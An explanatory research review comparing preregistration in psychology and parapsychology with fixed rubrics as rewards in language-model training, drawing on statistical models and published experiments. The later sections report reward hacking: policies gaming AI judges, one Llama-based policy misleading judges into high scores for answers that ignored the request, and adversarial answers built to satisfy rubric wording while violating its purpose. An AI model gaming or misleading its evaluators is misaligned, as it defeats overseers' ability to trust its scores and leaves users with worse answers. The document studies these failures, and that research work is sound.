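Peer review of the plan didn't make hypotheses easier to find. On average, a little over two-thirds of an article's hypotheses were clearly identifiable in both Registered Reports and standard articles. O'Mahony suggests that standard articles may owe some of their clarity to authors who wrote the hypothesis after seeing the results, when a precise prediction is easy to state. Despite some critics' fears, Registered Reports don't seem to discourage exploration. They included exploratory analyses more often than standard articles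 did, and authors separated these more clearly from the planned tests.

### Rating the method before the result

A lower success rate could also come from worse studies, because a sloppy experiment can miss real effects. In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and colleagues had 353 researchers judge the quality of 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison articles. About half the comparison articles had the same lead author as a Registered Report, and the rest came from the same journal on a similar topic. Each reviewer read one article of each kind in random order. They rated the question and proposed method before seeing the results, then the analysis and findings, and finally the article as a whole.

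Registered Reports averaged higher than standard articles on all 19 criteria. The differences were substantial for the rigour of the method, the rigour of the analysis and overall quality. They were slight for the novelty of the question and for whether the findings would inspire new research, where the estimates were also compatible with a small advantage for standard articles. The 19 results are weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be, because a reviewer who admires an article will tend to rate it higher on every criterion.

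The study compared articles by the same lead author, which makes it less likely that Registered Reports look better only because careful researchers choose them. Reviewers also rated the methods before seeing the results, so a disappointing result couldn't lower those ratings. The Center for Open Science promotes Registered Reports, and two of the study's leaders worked there at some point, so it has a clear interest in the outcome. The researchers still call the evidence preliminary and ask for a randomised trial.

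Journals in the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* are now each running a randomised trial of Registered Revisions, a related policy that applies early acceptance to the extra work reviewers request. The evidence on full Registered Reports is still observational. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of the evidence in psychology presented at the SIPS conference, found limited evidence of better reporting of null results, more transparency and higher quality. It found a particular need for research on how journals review these articles, since the benefits may depend on how well they do it.

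Some authors still depart from their plans, even though journals now offer Registered Reports. Peter Clayson and colleagues found 385 preregistered studies and Registered Reports that recorded the brain's electrical activity, 92 of which had led to published papers. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, only 15 of the 92 fully followed their plans, and on average the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered. The figures combine both kinds of study, so they don't show how much more closely researchers followed the reviewed plans. Clayson's own study was a Registered Report, and its authors listed their deviations.

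### A field where the hypotheses may all be false

In mainstream psychology, nobody knows what share of hypotheses is true, so the riskier-hypotheses explanation is hard to dismiss. Parapsychology largely avoids this problem. Its researchers test for extra-sensory perception (knowledge gained without the ordinary senses) and psychokinesis (the mind's direct influence on physical or living systems). On the common view that neither exists, $p$ is zero and the formula reduces to 5% regardless of power, so neither riskier hypotheses nor larger samples can change the expected rate of positive results. A rate much above 5% must then come from bias or faulty experiments.

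Parapsychologists were also early to worry about selective reporting. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe a scheme that Martin Johnson, a professor at Utrecht, proposed in 1974. Researchers would write their article without the results and wait for an editor to promise publication before starting the experiment. Johnson and his colleague Sybo Schouten founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology* and adopted a version of this policy in 1976, nearly forty years before mainstream psychology journals did. The journal printed both registered and ordinary articles until the early 1990s.

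In 2012 Jim Kennedy and Caroline Watt started a study registry at the University of Edinburgh's Koestler Parapsychology Unit. Researchers who submit a study as a confirmatory test must state details such as their rules for excluding data and whether each statistical test is one- or two-sided. The administrators review each plan and have asked for changes to almost every submission. They post accepted plans publicly, and researchers can't alter or withdraw a plan after testing begins. The registry doesn't promise publication in a journal. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) compared the registry's confirmatory studies with unregistered ones from the nine journals that had published registered studies.

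| | Registered | Not registered |
|---|---|---|
| *European Journal of Parapsychology*, 1976 to 1993: significant hypotheses | 11 of 131 (8.4%) | 66 of 232 (28.4%) |
| Koestler registry and nine journals, 2012 to 2025: significant hypotheses | 16 of 100 (16%) | 95 of 204 (46.6%) |
| The same studies: experiments with at least one significant hypothesis | 14 of 42 (33%) | 59 of 93 (63%) |

If psychic abilities don't exist, the unregistered researchers in the later comparison got significant results about nine times as often as they should have. The four choices in *False-Positive Psychology* would be more than enough to produce that rate. Selective publication could also produce it, but only if journals published every false positive and about one null result in seventeen.

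In both comparisons, the registered rate was about a third of the unregistered one. Johnson's journal mainly reduced researchers' motive to adjust their analyses to get positive results. It asked for hypotheses and planned statistics, but its requirements were looser than those of modern journals. The original submissions seem to be lost, so no one can check whether researchers followed their plans. The Koestler registry mainly reduced the opportunity to adjust analyses, through detailed plans and public records. It also asks researchers to post their results, so the registered group can include failures that never reached a journal. Some of the gap may therefore come from counting these unpublished null results rather than from a change in how researchers analysed their data.

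The Koestler result seems to conflict with van den Akker and colleagues' finding that preregistered psychology studies had about as many positive results as similar studies that were not preregistered. Wiseman and Watt suggest that differences in scrutiny explain this, because nobody reviews most plans on psychology's large registries and researchers can more easily hide a failed study there. They recommend smaller, specialised registries whose administrators can read every plan.

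Another possible reason is that the same improvement may be easier to see in parapsychology, if more of its hypotheses are false. Registration can remove false positives only from false hypotheses. If it cuts the rate of positive results for false hypotheses from 30% to 5%, the overall positive rate falls by 25 points in a field where every hypothesis is false, but by only 12.5 points where half are true. The matched comparison in psychology was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 12.5 points.

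Neither comparison is a randomized experiment, since researchers chose whether to register, and both papers describe their analyses as exploratory. In the earlier comparison, the two coders worked from copies without the page that identified registered articles, and neither the type of psychic ability nor the year explained the difference. Wiseman and Watt don't report similar blinding for the later one, and they disagreed at first on about 15% of the papers, mostly over how many hypotheses a study had. They also counted the registered hypotheses from the plans and the unregistered ones from the published papers, where failed hypotheses may have disappeared. That makes the gap larger, but legitimately so, because registration is partly meant to keep failed hypotheses from disappearing. Watt co-founded the registry, so she had an interest in its success.

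### If psychic abilities are real

People who think the effects are real can accept that registered studies find fewer of them. *Caroline Watt*, an entry in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, reports the clear decrease in the European journal and doesn't dispute it. The best reply for people who believe in the effects is that the rate didn't fall to the 5% expected by chance. The European journal's rate of 8.4% is consistent with chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0% to 16.8%. The Koestler figure of 16% is harder to dismiss, because its interval starts at 9.4%.

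The excess remains if we count experiments instead of hypotheses. The 42 registered experiments tested an average of 2.4 hypotheses each, so about five should have had at least one significant result by chance, but 14 did. Missing studies probably don't explain the excess. Fifteen of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies are not in the comparison, including eight that have yet to return results and five that the researchers discontinued. If all fifteen had tested the usual number of hypotheses and found no significant results, the rate would still be about 11.5%. A believer can therefore say that the registry has removed most of the bias and that a weak but real effect remains. By the formula, researchers would get a 16% rate if every hypothesis were true and their studies had 16% power.

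This reply brings back the confounds that parapsychology seemed to avoid. If some of the effects are real, the registered studies could have succeeded less often because they had less power or tested less likely hypotheses. But weak effects alone don't explain why 16% of registered studies succeeded compared with 46.6% of unregistered ones, unless the unregistered studies were much better at detecting the effects. Someone who believes in the effects still has to explain the 30-point gap, and bias is a plausible explanation whether or not the effects are real.

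Wiseman and Watt don't accept the remaining excess as good evidence for psychic ability. A registered plan can stop researchers from choosing a favourable analysis, but it can't correct an experiment in which participants can learn the targets by ordinary means or predict their order. If participants can see the cards reflected in the experimenter's glasses, their guesses will beat chance, and researchers who follow their plan exactly will still report a success.

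## What the science predicts for a fixed rubric in training

A fixed rubric limits the judge's freedom in scoring, but the policy can still search for answers that score well without being good. A simple statistical model separates the errors from these two sources and shows roughly how large each could be.

### A judge that picks its criterion

Suppose a judge can mark an answer by any of $m$ criteria, all equally good. Each criterion gives the answer's true quality plus an error. The errors are independent and normal, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the judge settles on a criterion before reading the answer, its average error is zero. If it leans towards the answer and uses whichever criterion gives the highest mark, it adds the largest of $m$ errors, which on average is

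$$\mathbb{E}[\max(E_1,\dots,E_m)].$$

If scores on the criteria differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, picking the highest-scoring criterion after seeing the results inflates the score by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two criteria, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. Fixing the criterion in advance removes this inflation.

The bonus does harm only if some answers get it and others don't. If a judge gave it to every answer, all the scores would rise by about 1.54 standard deviations. This would have little effect on training, which usually compares answers to the same question with one another. But suppose the judge favours long answers, so it marks the long one by whichever of ten criteria gives the highest score and the short one by a criterion picked blindly. The long answer will then win about half the time even if it is 1.5 standard deviations worse.

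A rubric can also do better by averaging all ten criteria instead of fixing a single one. The standard deviation of the error then falls from 1 to 0.32 because the errors partly cancel, but only if they are independent. A judge that mistakes confidence for accuracy may make the same mistake on every criterion.

### A policy that searches for high scores

Now suppose the criterion is fixed and the policy writes $n$ answers, of which training favours the highest-scoring one. Each answer's score is $S = T + E$, where $T$ is its quality and $E$ is the judge's error. If $T$ and $E$ are independent and normal with equal variance, the score gives no clue as to which of them made it high, so on average each contributes half:

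$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S=s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The largest of 50 standard normal draws averages 2.25. The score $S$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the highest score among 50 answers averages $2.25 \times 1.41 = 3.18$. On average, 1.59 of that is quality and 1.59 is error.

| Answers searched | Winning score | Quality of the winner | Error in its score | Quality if the judge made no errors |
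|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule that the real share of the gain equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If a judge's errors had half the standard deviation of quality, 80% of the gain would be real. Their analysis also suggests that periodically replacing the scoring model with a freshly trained one doesn't reduce this kind of loss.

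In a single contest between 50 answers, $E$ can be pure luck, but over a long training run the judge's consistent errors matter more. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's error into noise and bias. For a long run, $E$ can reasonably be treated as mostly bias.

Picking the best of many normal draws sounds too simple to describe real training, but there is good evidence that it comes close. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a large scoring model supply up to 300,000 preferences between answers, trained much smaller scoring models on them, and then optimized answers against the small models. They measured the gain by the large model's scores. It grew roughly as

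$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of preferences and $K$ measures how far the policy may move from the original model. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It means that gains stop at whichever runs out first, the information in the scorer or the search. Searching harder than the scorer's information justifies risks optimizing its mistakes. These were trained scoring models rather than rubrics, and it isn't obvious what would play the role of $M$ for a rubric.

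### Errors that are rare but large

If errors in the score are normally distributed, more searching is wasteful but never harmful, since quality keeps rising with the score. But Gao and colleagues found that in practice, quality rose at first and then fell while the reward was still going up. They mainly blame answers unlike any the scoring model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

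A loophole in a rubric can have the same effect. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds ten points to its score and nothing to its quality, and everything else is as before. The chance that at least one answer contains the phrase is 5% among 50 answers and 63% among 1,000, and when one does, it will almost always win. As the search grows from 50 answers to 1,000, the average winning score rises from 3.5 to 8.3, while the winner's average quality falls from 1.51 to 0.97.

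A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than quality has, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. By their rough rule for such errors, even a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.99 is unsafe for selecting fewer than the top 14%. With normal errors, the correlation only falls towards zero, extremely slowly.

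Developers often penalize a policy for moving far from the original model, partly to guard against such problems. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward under this penalty while being no more useful than the original model. They found no clear sign of heavy tails in the scoring models they tested, and they point out that capping the reward prevents this failure. A rubric score is normally capped, because an answer can't do better than meet every criterion. The cap limits the reward a policy can get from a loophole, but a bad answer wrongly marked as meeting every criterion still earns the maximum.

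Most of these results also assume that the errors are unrelated to quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a case in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, so maximizing the measure minimizes the goal. Something similar could happen with a rubric if padding an answer helped it meet more criteria but also added false statements.

It also matters whether a judge errs by giving credit or by refusing it. Wrongly refusing credit may discourage a good habit, but wrongly giving it rewards behavior that the policy can then repeat. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable scoring in training, concludes that judges using rubrics err mostly by giving undeserved credit. On science questions, one weak judge wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly refused 4.4%.

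### How scientists' evasions carry over

The ways scientists get around their plans have close counterparts in rubric training. *Big little lies*, a catalogue of p-hacking strategies, and *How to Crack Pre-registration* (Yamada, 2018) together describe most of the evasions in the first column below.

| What a scientist can do | Counterpart with a rubric | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Write a vague plan | Include a criterion such as "gives enough detail" | Developer |
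| Register after seeing the results | Write the rubric around answers the model already gives | Developer |
| Register many studies and report the successes | Train with many rubrics and report the best run | Developer |
| Leave out a failed hypothesis | Drop the criteria on which the model did badly | Developer |
| Depart from the plan without saying so | Read the same criterion more strictly for some answers | Judge |
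| Repeat an experiment until it works | Produce many answers until one gets credit | Policy |
| Meet a requirement in form only | Mention the right topic without making the required claim | Policy |

Developers are in much the same position as scientists, so the remedies from science should work for them too. They can date the rubric, publish all of it and record every training run. Yamada thinks well-funded laboratories can most easily use evasions such as registering many studies, because they can afford to discard experiments. The same applies to companies that can afford many training runs.

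Those remedies do little to stop the policy from earning undeserved credit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified such credit in their experiments. The judge had accepted half of a two-part requirement, treated something unstated as stated, or accepted a related point instead of the exact one. Even a perfectly dated and public rubric would have allowed all three errors. Splitting "names the drug and its maximum dose" into two criteria would prevent the first.

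### Where the analogy fails

Unlike a scientist, who writes a plan and then has to follow it, a policy neither writes the rubric nor promises to follow it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, the policy never saw the rubric, only the score. Seeing the criteria makes a large difference. When the researchers put them into the original medical model's instructions, its answers scored 0.75 out of 1 with the reference panel, higher than the model scored at any point during training with a weak judge when it wasn't shown the criteria.

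A policy is more like a scientist trying to get a paper past a journal's editors than one following a plan. The threshold of p < 0.05 was a criterion fixed in advance for everyone, and researchers learned to meet it without making real discoveries. So p-hacking is evidence about fixed criteria as well as flexible ones. Klonsky (2024), in *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis*, argues that psychology has repeatedly spoiled useful tools by turning them into targets. One leading journal came to favor articles with several studies, and its average rose from 1.6 studies per article in 1982 to 5.1 in 2016. Yet only 23% of its findings replicated in a large project, the lowest rate of the three journals tested. Its subject matter may be harder to replicate for other reasons, but the extra studies didn't guarantee reliable results. Klonsky expects preregistration badges to become targets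 and lose their value too.

The policy can also exploit a fixed rubric without any motive. Gelman and Loken showed that honest researchers can bias their results without noticing, but those researchers still hoped to find something. Wang and colleagues made a judge give extra reward for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature without being told about the bonus. They suspect that in the other two the policy rarely produced the feature, so there was little to reinforce. Appeals to honesty and disclosure rules do some good among scientists, but they can't influence a policy that has no motive. A more capable model might manipulate the judge deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas could fail if that happened.

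Training also involves far more repetition than any psychologist could manage with an experiment. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs went through 12,519 questions five times and produced 16 answers to each question every time, which makes about a million scored answers. A loophole that appears by accident in one answer in 10,000 would turn up about 100 times even if the policy learned nothing from it, and each success makes the next more likely. However, developers can keep every answer and score, which gives them a far more complete record of the search than anyone has of a scientist's discarded analyses.

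Registered Reports, an effective reform in science, commit a journal to publishing a study whatever its results. Training has no real equivalent, because a policy that earned the same reward for every answer would learn nothing. Developers can only limit how far the model optimizes against the rubric, by stopping early or by penalizing movement away from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early and gave no better quality for a given amount of movement. Developers could still make a similar commitment themselves by promising to publish a test's results before they know how their model did.

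### Why a plan might help at all

Maziarz observes that supporters of preregistration agree that it makes results more credible but disagree about why. The reason matters for rubrics because the benefit could come from freezing the criteria, publishing them or thinking hard about them.

On the most familiar account, a plan helps by limiting the researcher's choices. Maziarz cites Hardwicke and Wagenmakers, who think even a plan that covers only some decisions has some value, and Lakens and colleagues, who think only a complete plan prevents the bias. If this account is right, a fixed rubric should help even if its criteria are ordinary, because the judge can no longer adjust them. Developers could test this by giving two judges the same criteria, fixing the weights for one and letting the other choose them after reading the answers. In Ebersole's experiment on child care, committing to a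 method removed the influence of prior beliefs, which is a good reason to expect the two judges to differ.

Lakens has also defended preregistration for letting other people see how severe a test was, meaning how likely a false claim was to fail it. The equivalent for a rubric is how often bad answers fail, which developers can measure by submitting answers they know to be bad. Unlike a scientific test, a rubric can become less severe during training, so developers would have to keep measuring its severity on the policy's latest answers.

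Rubin, one of the main critics, replies that readers don't need to know whether a researcher made a choice before or after seeing the data if they have other grounds for trusting the research. Rubin and Donkin have also argued that exploratory tests can be more convincing than planned ones. A developer who accepted this would worry less about when a rubric was written and more about whether the trained model still looked better under several other reasonable rubrics. That check is sensible in any case, although it would miss a flaw shared by all the rubrics.

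Writing a plan may also help simply by making researchers think. Some simulate data before collecting any, and find out early that their design can't answer the question. If this is the main benefit, writing the plan carefully matters more than freezing it. *Checking the Checkers* reports a comparison that gives this some support. Policies trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while those trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0. The content of the rubrics could explain that gap, whereas their timing doesn't obviously explain it.

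Szollosi and colleagues make the most basic objection. As Maziarz summarizes it, they think results are credible when a theory explains the phenomenon well, and that correct statistical testing can't substitute for this. A rubric is in effect a theory of what makes an answer good, and freezing a poor theory doesn't improve it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) partly supports this objection. In about 130,000 requests to five AI judges, clearer rubrics made the judges agree more with one another but no more with humans. The researchers had committed to their hypotheses and tests before collecting any verdicts, though only in their own files and not in a public registry. Developers therefore can't take agreement between judges as proof that the criteria are right, although the result is consistent with the claim that fixed criteria limit a judge's choices.

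### Six predictions

If the lessons from science carry over to training, and the differences between the two matter in the ways described, the following predictions should hold in training experiments. The second is the most likely to hold because it requires only a fallible judge and a persistent search. The first is less certain because psychologists' plans had little measurable effect on their rate of positive results.

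1. With the same judge and questions, a policy trained with a fixed rubric will do better in the eyes of a reference panel than one trained with free judging, especially where good and bad answers are hard to tell apart. Free judging would refute this by doing as well or better in a fair comparison. If the advantage were just as large where one answer is plainly wrong, the rubric would probably be helping for some reason other than limiting the judge's choices.

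2. Even with a fixed rubric, the training judge's score will rise faster than the reference panel's score on the same criteria. The prediction fails if the two rise together throughout a long run with a judge known to make mistakes. In the model with normal errors, the undeserved share of the gain stays constant however long the search, so a growing share would be a sign of loopholes.

3. A more accurate judge will narrow that gap but won't make up for anything the rubric leaves out. Judges who see no rubric should therefore find that the policy has improved less than its score suggests, or has become worse. They would refute this by approving of the trained policy as often as judges with the rubric do.

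4. More precise criteria will make a judge's verdicts more consistent, but they will improve the policy only if they describe what experts actually want. It would count against this if clearer wording, with no change in what the rubric rewards, reliably brought trained policies closer to experts' preferences.

5. A frozen rubric will become less useful as the policy changes, and a rubric revised in response to new failures will do better in long runs. This assumes that whoever revises it doesn't pick the changes that make the model look best. If independent evaluators found frozen rubrics doing just as well late in training, the case for revising them would be weak.

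6. Tests that developers commit to before a model exists will produce fewer favourable results than tests they choose afterwards, as Registered Reports produce fewer positive results than standard articles. Similar success rates on tests of similar difficulty would refute this, provided the developers published all the tests they had committed to.

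## Rubrics compared with free judging as a training reward

In July 2025, two research teams each trained the same model twice, once with a judge that had criteria for each question and once with the same judge judging freely. The model trained with criteria did better in both experiments. This fits the prediction that a fixed rubric beats free judging, but the rubrics also gave the judges information and structure that the free judges lacked. Both teams also measured success partly with other checklists.

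### Medical and science questions

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 20,000 science questions. Stronger OpenAI models had written a rubric for each question, using a reference answer. During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. Under free judging, GPT-4o-mini received only the question and the answer, and scored the answer from 1 to 10. In the most successful rubric condition, it also received the rubric but still gave one overall score.

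On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than the freely judged one. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7%. The smaller gain is more convincing because multiple-choice questions have right answers. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini graded answers against a list of criteria in both training and the final evaluation. A policy that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly when using a checklist would therefore score well whether or not doctors preferred them.

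The reference answers also account for part of the gain, since the free judge was not given them. A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training questions and 1,000 test questions from HealthBench, makes it possible to separate their effect from that of the rubrics.

| HealthBench score | No rubric | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees a reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| The judge or the rubric's author sees one | 31.7% | 35.9% |

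Showing the free judge a reference answer closed about two-thirds of the gap between the worst and best conditions. Adding a rubric raised scores by 8 points without a reference answer and by 4 points with one.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics that different models wrote without reference answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, the policy scored 32.7%, about 9 points more than with GPT-4o-mini as a free judge. The rubrics can't have contained much information that the judge lacked, so this is the study's best evidence that having criteria in advance helps in itself. But the free judge had to score each answer immediately, whereas the model writing the rubric could reason about the question first. A free judge that listed its own considerations after reading each answer might have done just as well.

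Other results suggest that limiting the judge's freedom wasn't the main benefit of rubrics. In one condition, the judge marked each criterion separately and a formula combined the marks using fixed weights. The policy did less well overall than when the judge gave a single mark, which leaves the judge more freedom. Removing each criterion's importance label didn't hurt either (38.8% without the labels and 37.2% with them). Using the same four generic criteria for every question worked less well than using criteria written for each question, although both sets were equally fixed.

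The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Across four judges, it ranged from 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter one. With GPT-4o-mini it was 2.6 points, or about 10%, well below the headline figure.

### Checklists for everyday requests

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used 130,000 requests that people had made to chatbots. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a checklist for each request and scored two answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each item. Where a short program could also check an item, such as whether a certain word appeared, the researchers averaged the program's result with the model's score. For comparison, the same model scored answers using a nearly identical prompt without a checklist.

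| Benchmark | Before training | Free judge | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (format rules that a program can check) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (share of listed requirements met) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (answers that meet every constraint) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (wins against GPT-4) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (wins against GPT-4, adjusted for length) | 36.2 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

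Training with the free judge didn't improve the model on any of the five benchmarks and made it worse on most. The checklist's lead was largest on InFoBench, which is a kind of checklist itself. It was smallest on IFEval, at 3.4 points, but that result doesn't depend on an AI judge. The programs explain only part of the lead, since the checklist-trained model still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them. The paper's title is too strong, because a model trained with Skywork, a specialised scoring model, did better than the checklist-trained model on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, though it did worse on IFEval and FollowBench.

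One of the paper's examples suggests why the free judge did so badly. A user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. The free judge gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages. With a checklist for accuracy and completeness, the same judge gave the translation 95 and the fragments 0. The free judge hardly seems to have applied any criteria, which is a different problem from the bias that Gelman and Loken described. The checklist may have helped mainly by making the judge check the responses at all.

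The experiment also put little optimization pressure on the judge. The model trained on pairs of answers it had written before training began, so it could not generate new answers and learn from the judge's scores on them. Even so, early versions sometimes learned to give an overview of a response instead of the response itself, and Viswanathan and colleagues added a general criterion for answering the request directly.

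They also compared checklists written from the request alone with checklists written after reading answers of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail. The second method did better on IFEval (78.6 against 76.9) and FollowBench (75.3 against 72.8), and equally well on InFoBench. Training with checklists written from the request alone left the model slightly worse on IFEval than before training. These results support the compromise of reading a trial batch of answers before freezing the criteria.

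### Longer training against a judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their policies wrote new answers for up to 1,200 training steps, four times as many as in the medical experiment. The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the standard of good judgement and trained smaller judges to reproduce its marks. Some judges gave a mark immediately, while others reasoned first. All had general rules about accuracy, helpfulness and following instructions, but most had no criteria for the particular question.

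The policies easily gamed the judges that didn't reason. Most of these policies eventually got the maximum score from the judge used to train them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Neither a larger judge nor a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the fall, though the larger judge delayed it.

Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with gpt-oss-120b too. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one policy, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to mislead judges into giving high scores to answers that didn't do what the user asked. The answers also misled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The researchers rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b several times to guard against such answers, without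 success.

The reasoning judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, so they may have picked up its blind spots. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, policies still gamed the judges, but gpt-oss-120b detected this. GPT-4.1's mistakes show that some blind spots are shared more widely. A stronger judge that was not used in training can therefore miss reward hacking completely, so the July 2025 results that rest only on AI judges are less reliable than those on GPQA-Diamond and IFEval.

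The same study also tested rubrics. Gpt-oss-120b wrote one for each question without seeing any answers, and a judge that didn't reason used these rubrics both while learning to judge and while training the policy. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 42 to 61, but a trained judge's only from 88 to 90. The policy runs used the trained judge, and the policies gamed it much as they had without rubrics.

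This is the clearest result against the prediction that rubrics beat free judging, although a rubric could add little to a judge that already agreed so well with the standard. It also shows that such agreement guarantees little, because the judge had learned to mark ordinary answers correctly and training then produced very unusual ones.

### What human experts preferred

Few teams can afford to have people judge the final answers. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did so in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, which trained a model to write research plans. Another model extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each of thousands of published papers, and a frozen copy of the model being trained graded the plans. Machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing the trained and original models' plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the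 time and thought it more thorough, but they more often found the original model's plan feasible and free of needless complexity.

The experts compared the trained model with its untrained version, not with one trained using a free judge. Their verdict is good evidence that training with rubrics can produce real improvements, but it doesn't establish that free judging would have done worse. Goel and colleagues also trained a smaller model with only their seven general guidelines, without goal-specific criteria. It met 21% of the criteria on test goals, compared with 30% for a model trained with both the guidelines and goal-specific criteria. A stronger AI judge scored both models against the goal-specific criteria, which favours the model trained on criteria of the same kind.

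Scoring in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) was much less independent, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers. The researchers did this deliberately, so that disagreements between two models wouldn't affect their comparison of ways to build a rubric. But an improvement measured this way may only mean that the policy moved closer to GPT-4.1's preferences.

### Who writes the criteria

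In March 2026, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested in *RubricBench* how much it matters who writes a rubric. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, often because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. Experts wrote a rubric for each pair from the instruction, without seeing the answers. Each judge then chose the better answer without a rubric, with one it wrote itself, and with the experts' rubric.

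| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, and the no-rubric scores are so low because the researchers picked pairs that mislead judges. The judges' own rubrics and the experts' rubrics were both fixed in advance and divided into separate criteria, so the gap of 22 to 28 points between them comes from the content of the criteria. For three of the four judges, that gap was several times the gain from using their own rubric instead of none.

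Model-written rubrics covered explicit instructions well but often left out constraints that experts took for granted. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required a request for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge rejected a response that requested the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%. A policy trained on such a rubric would learn to make up missing figures. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly barely helped.

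The medical training experiment seems to contradict this, because rubrics written by a model did as well as rubrics written by physicians (35.9% and 34.8% on HealthBench). But that model had a reference answer, while the models in *RubricBench* had only the instruction. In the research-planning study, where the model worked from a published paper, experts rated 84% of its criteria as necessary for a good plan. Models may be much better at turning a good answer into criteria than at working out what a good answer needs. It's also possible that GPT-4o-mini, which graded the medical answers, couldn't detect what the physicians' rubrics had improved.

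Even with the experts' rubrics, the best judges chose wrongly about 15% of the time. Some of those errors happened because judges still used their own discretion. When two answers met every criterion, one judge broke the tie by adding a criterion about healthy hydration. Other judges found that an answer failed an essential requirement but let a better explanation make up for it.

### Testing a rubric before using it

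Judges can apply a rubric consistently and still reward the wrong things, so *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) proposed testing rubrics as one would test a measuring instrument. Its audit covers general rubrics that developers reuse across many questions. It tests whether the criteria are well formed, whether different judges give similar scores, whether the scores predict human preferences, and how easily a bad answer can score well. For the last test, one model reads a criterion and writes an answer meant to satisfy its wording while violating its purpose. This attack succeeds if the judge gives the answer at least 7 out of 10 and another model confirms the violation.

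The audit compared the team's own rubrics with those from five existing methods, including AgentEval, Inverse CAI and Auto-Rubric.

| Source of the rubric | Agreement between judges (1 is perfect) | Successful attacks | Human preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, original | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
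| PReMISE, repaired against attacks | 0.52 | 36% | 64.9% |

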